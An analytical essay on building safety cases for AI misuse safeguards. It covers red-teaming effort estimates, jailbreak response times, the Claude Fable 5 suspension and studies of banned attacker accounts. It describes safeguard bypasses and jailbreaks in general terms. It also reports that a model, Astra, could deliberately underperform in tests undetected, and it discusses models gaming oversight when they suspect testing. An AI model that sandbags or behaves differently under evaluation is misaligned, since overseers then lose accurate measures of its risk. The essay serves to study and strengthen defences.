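Knowing precisely how much effort it takes to defeat a model's safeguards doesn't settle whether a developer should release the model. If defeating them takes 300 hours, that might discourage nearly every criminal or hardly any. A safety case is an argument meant to connect the measured effort to the release decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the term from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which calls for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

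The simplest safety argument is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. OpenAI can't make that argument for Astra, which it rates Critical, so its case for safety has to depend on the protections.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in 2025, sets out five steps. First, the developer turns its usage rules into requirements and states which attackers it has in mind. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from being able to carry out cyberattacks". Second, it lists its safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time. Third, it gathers evidence that outsiders either produce or check. Fourth, it plans regular retesting. Fifth, it combines everything into a justification that outsiders can criticise.

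Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, filled in these steps for an imaginary developer.

**Threat actors.** Their attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that developers' cyber capability thresholds also focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although such groups could do great harm. OpenAI does consider well-resourced attackers for Astra, so a case about novices would cover only part of its threat model.

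**Effort.** Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the likely routes to harm. Testers try to get the requests answered, in any order and wording, and a grader compares each answer with what an unprotected model would give. This produces a curve for each tester of requests answered against hours spent. Banning testers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds hours to their total, based on how long a separate team needed to get new accounts.

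**Rise in risk.** Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success does. The annual risk is the number of attempts, times the average chance of success, times the damage. The safeguards enter as a delay. If w is the number of hours of work with an unprotected model, and e is the number of extra hours needed to get the same answers past the safeguards, then:

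chance of success after w + e hours with safeguards = chance after w hours without them

The developer calculates the risk with the protected model, subtracts the risk if the model didn't exist, and compares the difference with a limit it set in advance.

**Response time.** If someone publishes a universal jailbreak after release, the extra hours drop to almost nothing. The imaginary developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict the model within a month of seeing the risk approach its limit. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to reach the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so one month was fast enough.

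### A worked example

Suppose that 100 low-skilled criminals a year each try to build a serious cyberattack. It takes 700 hours without the model and 100 hours with an unprotected one, and the safeguards add 300 hours. Anyone who puts in the hours succeeds, but in every 100 hours half of those still working give up. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Situation | Hours needed | Share who persist | Successful attacks a year |
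|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 700 | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| Model with safeguards | 400 | 6.3% | 6.3 |
| Unprotected model | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Now suppose a universal jailbreak appears once a year and takes a month to fix. Eleven months at a rate of 6.3 attacks a year and one month at a rate of 50 a year add up to 9.9 attacks. Without the model there would have been 0.8, so the model adds 9.1.

Changing the inputs by a factor of two shows how much each one matters:

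| Change | Attacks added by the model each year |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1 |
| 200 criminals instead of 100 | 18.2 |
| Safeguards add 150 hours instead of 300 | 19.6 |
| Half give up every 200 hours instead of every 100 | 20.0 |
| Repairs take two months instead of one | 12.8 |
| Safeguards add 600 hours | 4.1 |
| Safeguards add 600 hours, and repairs take two months | 8.2 |

With safeguards of ordinary strength, the estimated harm depends most on how the hours they add compare with the criminals' patience. Halving the hours or doubling the patience more than doubles the harm, because both affect the share of criminals who persist. Red-teaming measures the hours but not the patience or the number of criminals. Estimates of those two come from expert judgement and could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

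Once the safeguards add 600 hours, the model saves a criminal time only during the month when the jailbreak works. All of the added attacks happen in that month, so doubling the repair time doubles their number. Making the safeguards even harder to defeat doesn't reduce these attacks, since a criminal would already do just as well without the model. A developer with strong safeguards may therefore benefit more from faster repairs than from another round of testing.

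In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, repairing a jailbreak within a month is fast enough because attackers need a long time to make use of the model. Cyberattacks can be much faster. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours to get through AISI's simulated company network. At that speed, even a developer that repaired a jailbreak within a day might be too late to stop an attack. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

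They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so its figure of 9.1 attacks a year is not a prediction. A developer could choose a pessimistic value for every input, but they warn that repeated false alarms would burden companies unnecessarily. The calculation is probably most useful for finding which uncertain input the decision depends on.

### Are the testers good enough?

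The argument fails if real attackers are better than the testers. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of defeating safeguards, paying them well for success, replacing the weakest, and making sure none owns shares in the developer. Testers should also have everything an attacker could get, including other AI models and any jailbreaks for sale.

This should be enough to outmatch a typical novice, but it is much less convincing against an intelligence service, which can employ equally skilled people for longer. A large group of less skilled users can also match a team of experts. If 10,000 curious users are each only a hundredth as likely as a professional to find a jailbreak in an hour, together they search as effectively as 100 professionals, and one of them may post the result. Better access helps the testers keep up with a crowd, but not indefinitely, so any measurement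 before release of the effort needed to find a jailbreak is provisional.

### Attacks that nobody has thought of

Tests can include only attacks that someone has already invented. Developers can reduce this problem by searching for new techniques and by keeping some attackers out of training, as OpenAI did. Clymer and colleagues add that a developer shouldn't train its safeguards on the testers' attacks, except for routine repairs it would also make after release.

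A better reply is to stop relying on the testers to find everything. In the simulation of a universal jailbreak, the developer assumes that the safeguards suddenly fail completely, for whatever reason, and checks whether it could react before the harm became unacceptable. The case then still holds under an unknown attack if the developer notices the attack and acts in time. That seems a good answer for slow kinds of harm, but for an attack that takes 15 hours, the developer still needs safeguards that rarely fail.

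### Harm assembled from permitted pieces

A test that grades one answer at a time would miss an attack that a criminal splits into harmless-looking requests. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers break a request into parts, collect useful passages from any number of conversations and submit them together. The grader judges whether the tester obtained the forbidden information, however many steps it took.

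OpenAI's use of ExploitBench gives some of the same protection, because a finished exploit counts as a failure even if no single message looked dangerous. But the test has to include the right finished products, and attackers can use a model to cause harm in many ways. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If testers can't get even those past the safeguards, they probably can't get the others past them. This is reasonable for tasks that resemble each other, but blocking browser exploits is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a long intrusion that uses mostly ordinary administrator commands. Tests that last a few days also can't show whether the developer would connect requests that a criminal spreads over months and several accounts.

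### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested might refuse more firmly than it would for a customer. Its jailbreak scores would then overstate how well it resists jailbreaks in real use. OpenAI tracks a broader problem it calls oversight gaming, in which a model reasons about how OpenAI will grade or monitor it and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when its testers pushed it to.

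The objection that a model may recognize a test and behave differently has less force for misuse. A tester's jailbreak can be word for word the same as a criminal's, so the model has little basis for telling them apart. Classifiers outside the model judge the text, and nothing would lead them to treat a test differently. A model inclined to deceive its developer would also need some specific motive for helping strangers commit crimes.

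The objection is much stronger when the danger is the model's own unauthorised action. Clymer and colleagues dismiss rare misbehaviour partly because their hypothetical assistant can't cause large-scale harm alone. They also thought, in May 2025, that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. The first assumption no longer holds for a Critical model, and Astra's ability to underperform undetected casts doubt on the second. An argument that people can't easily misuse Astra would barely address this danger, so OpenAI needs a separate one, based on containment and monitoring that would work even if the model behaved well only when it thought someone was testing it.

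## What happens to the safeguards after release

Paid testers from four organisations attacked Astra's safeguards before launch. Once access widened, any customer could attack them for as long as they liked. If the public soon finds a serious jailbreak that the testers missed, the tests were too short or too easy. Release is therefore a check on the earlier results, but a failure at that stage can harm real people.

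The speed of repair also matters after release. In the invented example of 100 criminals, when the safeguards added 600 hours, all of the additional attacks came in the month between when a universal jailbreak appeared and when it was fixed.

### From a report to a repair

Suppose a hobbyist finds a wording that gets Astra to write working exploits, and tells OpenAI. The repair then takes five steps:

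1. The developer learns of the jailbreak, from a report like this one or from its own monitors.
2. Staff reproduce it. This can take many attempts, because a model's answers vary. A jailbreak that works once in 50 tries will fail 20 times in a row about two-thirds of the time, so a quick check could dismiss a real weakness.
3. Staff grade it, ideally on a shared severity scale, to decide how urgent it is.
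4. Engineers fix it. They can often retrain a classifier without changing the model itself, and can restrict suspicious accounts while they work.
5. Staff rerun the jailbreak, along with older ones, on the repaired system and on every later model. They should also rerun harmless requests, because a repair can easily block too much.

The first step, learning that a jailbreak exists, is the least reliable. A criminal who finds a jailbreak won't report it, so the developer depends on monitors that the jailbreak may already have evaded. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor partly on real conversations that its investigators want it to catch, which helps with misuse that the monitor missed but somebody eventually noticed.

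OpenAI's rapid-response programme runs around the clock, but OpenAI sets no public deadline for repairs in its description of the programme. After problems in June, Anthropic promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks.

Staged access limits the harm that remaining weaknesses can cause. OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with the full cyber safeguards on, and says it is taking extra steps to restrict access by high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. If a jailbreak appears while only a few hundred vetted companies have the model, few of the people who could exploit it are criminals. But those companies want to use the model, so few are likely to spend time attacking it. A first week with no reported problems is therefore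 weak evidence that the safeguards work, and they will face a harder test when access widens.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before its public release.

OpenAI also runs a separate monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions as it works, to catch harmful actions that no user requested. In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitor can pause a task and ask the user to review it. Some requests from businesses that connect their own software to Astra have no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can raise an alert about one of these requests, but it can't connect them into a complete task or pause the task automatically. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss misbehaviour, and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

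### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

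In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, then, a weakness in the safeguards prompted the suspension. The suspension became a worldwide shutdown because the order depended on nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check. This account comes from the company that the order affected, and a letter without specific details gives outsiders little to compare it with.

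The bypass got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. An attacker with access to any of those models would have gained little from tricking Fable 5 into doing these tasks.

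Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but unlocks only the probably harmless requests in the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak is the most serious kind. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June.

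Anthropic has an interest in calling the bypass minor, but its comparison with weaker models is good evidence. It also reports that the US testing body CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. However, the comparison covers only what the bypass produced in Amazon's report. Anthropic doesn't describe any attempt to use the same technique on harder tasks, where Fable 5 would have been more useful than Haiku.

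The fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 tries. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which makes the product worse for programmers, even though Haiku would still do what the classifier blocks.

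The public could use the bypass for at most three days before Fable 5 went offline. The repair and the talks with the government took up to 18 more days. If Fable 5 had stayed on sale, customers could have used the bypass for up to three weeks.

The episode is fairly encouraging about Anthropic's safeguards but much less so about everything around them. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch and had predicted that people would find jailbreaks. The jailbreak that caused the trouble seems to have reached only the safety margin Anthropic had built in for such failures. But the company and the government had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from an emergency. Anthropic has since promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials when it finds a significant jailbreak.

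### The public record, and the silence about Astra

Few cases involving the leading models of 2026 are public. Besides the Fable 5 bypass, the main ones are the universal jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.5 and FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with a poorly sourced report about GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI may have tested GPT-5.5 before its release, which would make that case a warning rather than a failure in use. None of these other cases has a clear repair time. This is a serious gap because a universal jailbreak that works for six months poses a much greater risk than one that works for six hours.

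There seems to be no confirmed case of a customer breaking Astra's cyber safeguards after its release in September. OpenAI found new jailbreaks before launch and reported weaker resistance in Astra's successors, but neither is evidence that a customer did so.

The silence could mean that nobody has found a serious jailbreak. OpenAI may also have received a report of one and fixed it without an announcement, which is how the system is meant to work. Or a criminal may be keeping one private, since it stops working once OpenAI learns of it.

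The silence is more reassuring if a jailbreak would probably have become public. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thought at launch that there was a 50% chance of criminals finding a serious jailbreak by December. If 90% of such jailbreaks would have become public by then, silence should lower that estimate to 9%. If only 30% would have, it should fall only to 41%. The 30% figure seems closer to the truth for cyber, because neither the finder nor the developer has much reason to publish. OpenAI could make the lack of public jailbreaks far more informative by publishing how many jailbreak reports it receives, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long each one takes to fix.

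Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is consistent with strong safeguards, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of that period. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable or novel, not typical, and couldn't include misuse it hadn't noticed.

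### What 832 banned accounts reveal

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a larger study of older models. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators identified them. Anthropic banned more accounts than this over the year, but the study included only those with enough detail to match to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The matching produced 13,873 observations.

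The team scored each account from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or possible damage.

Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation. Malware was the most common request, from 560 accounts (67%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk attacker than lateral movement, and those 54 accounts averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The riskiest accounts were also three to five times as likely as the rest to ask for help copying stored passwords or planting hidden control pages on web servers.

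The usual warning signs were much less useful. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), as did the number of techniques used (0.27). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Attackers also posed similar risks whether they used the chat interface, the API or the coding tool.

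The finding about lateral movement is partly a result of the scoring method. The score counts possible damage, and someone who is already moving through a victim's network can do more damage than someone who is still writing malware. The finding still helps a developer decide whom to investigate first.

One attacker, a state-sponsored group that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, received the full 100 points. It had used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts, but it stood out because it had connected Claude to hacking tools and let the model run much of the operation, including choosing what to probe next. Anthropic expects this kind of set-up to remain a useful warning sign for longer than any single technique, because ordinary attackers are also starting to use AI inside victims' networks.

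As a result, Anthropic expanded its classifiers and probes to look for the techniques associated with high scores, and it is developing signals to detect long chains of actions that a model carries out by itself. On its most capable models, it also blocks requests such as ransomware development in real time. Real-time blocking matters because a ban comes only after a user has received help. The malware authors in the study had already used Claude for their work, and Guru and colleagues don't report how long the accounts operated before Anthropic banned them.

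The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and who left enough detail behind. A careful attacker who spread harmless-looking questions over ten accounts would probably be missing from it. This bias also affects the study's most alarming result, that the share of attackers at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

If half of all attackers were in the higher-risk group throughout the year, and Anthropic always caught 40% of the others, then raising the share it caught in the higher-risk group from 20% in the first half to 50% in the second would raise that group's share of banned accounts from 33% to 56%. Better detection could therefore produce the whole increase even if attackers hadn't changed. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more requests for work inside victims' networks. Better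 detection and a change in attackers' behavior probably both contributed, but we can't tell how much each did from banned accounts alone.

The bias can also grow, because a classifier trained on caught attackers will get better at catching similar people, and the next study will then include more of them. Anthropic could test for this by investigating a random sample of accounts that its systems had never flagged. Security firms could also work backwards from real break-ins to find out which models the intruders had used.

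### How long the protections matter

An attacker doesn't have to defeat Astra's safeguards if a model without them becomes just as capable. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the protections on a company's servers, as a thief could with stolen weights. Such a model may still refuse some requests, but The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that retrying was enough to get past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals of reverse-engineering tasks.

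In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight models with the leading closed ones on 70 narrow cyber tasks, including exploitation, reverse engineering and cryptography. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier, and V4-Pro performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

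GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. So within about four months of OpenAI adding protections for that level, anyone could download a model with similar scores on these tasks.

If the same lag applied to Astra, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's in 2027. The January to April estimate could easily be wrong by months, because narrow tasks don't measure whether a model can run a whole attack and because Astra was a large jump over its predecessor.

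AISI considers the gap a time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar help without safeguards. If the maker of the clinic's appointment software uses that time well, the thief who downloads an open-weight model next spring will find fewer ways in. But the clinic also has to install the fixes, so a browser that updates itself will benefit much more than a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in years.

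Safeguards may mainly burden defenders. Criminals can break the rules, steal an approved account or wait for an open-weight model, while an honest security worker without approval loses most of Astra's help with exploits. The Fable 5 repair supports this view, because Anthropic made ordinary debugging more frustrating to block work that eight other models could already do.

The two readings seem right about different abilities. A safeguard delays attackers while it blocks something that freely available models can't do. Once those models can do it, the safeguard does little except slow down honest users, and the developer should loosen it. Anthropic did something like this in Fable 5.1, when it let all users search source code for flaws. The case for a strict boundary is much stronger for Astra's ability to chain unknown flaws into a working attack, provided that enough defenders get access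 before freely available models catch up. If only a few hundred organisations get access, the extra months will do little to protect most of the world's software.

The gap could also close faster than AISI's figures suggest. The only case of misuse Anthropic reported for its strongest models was distillation, which could give another developer's model some of their ability without their safeguards.
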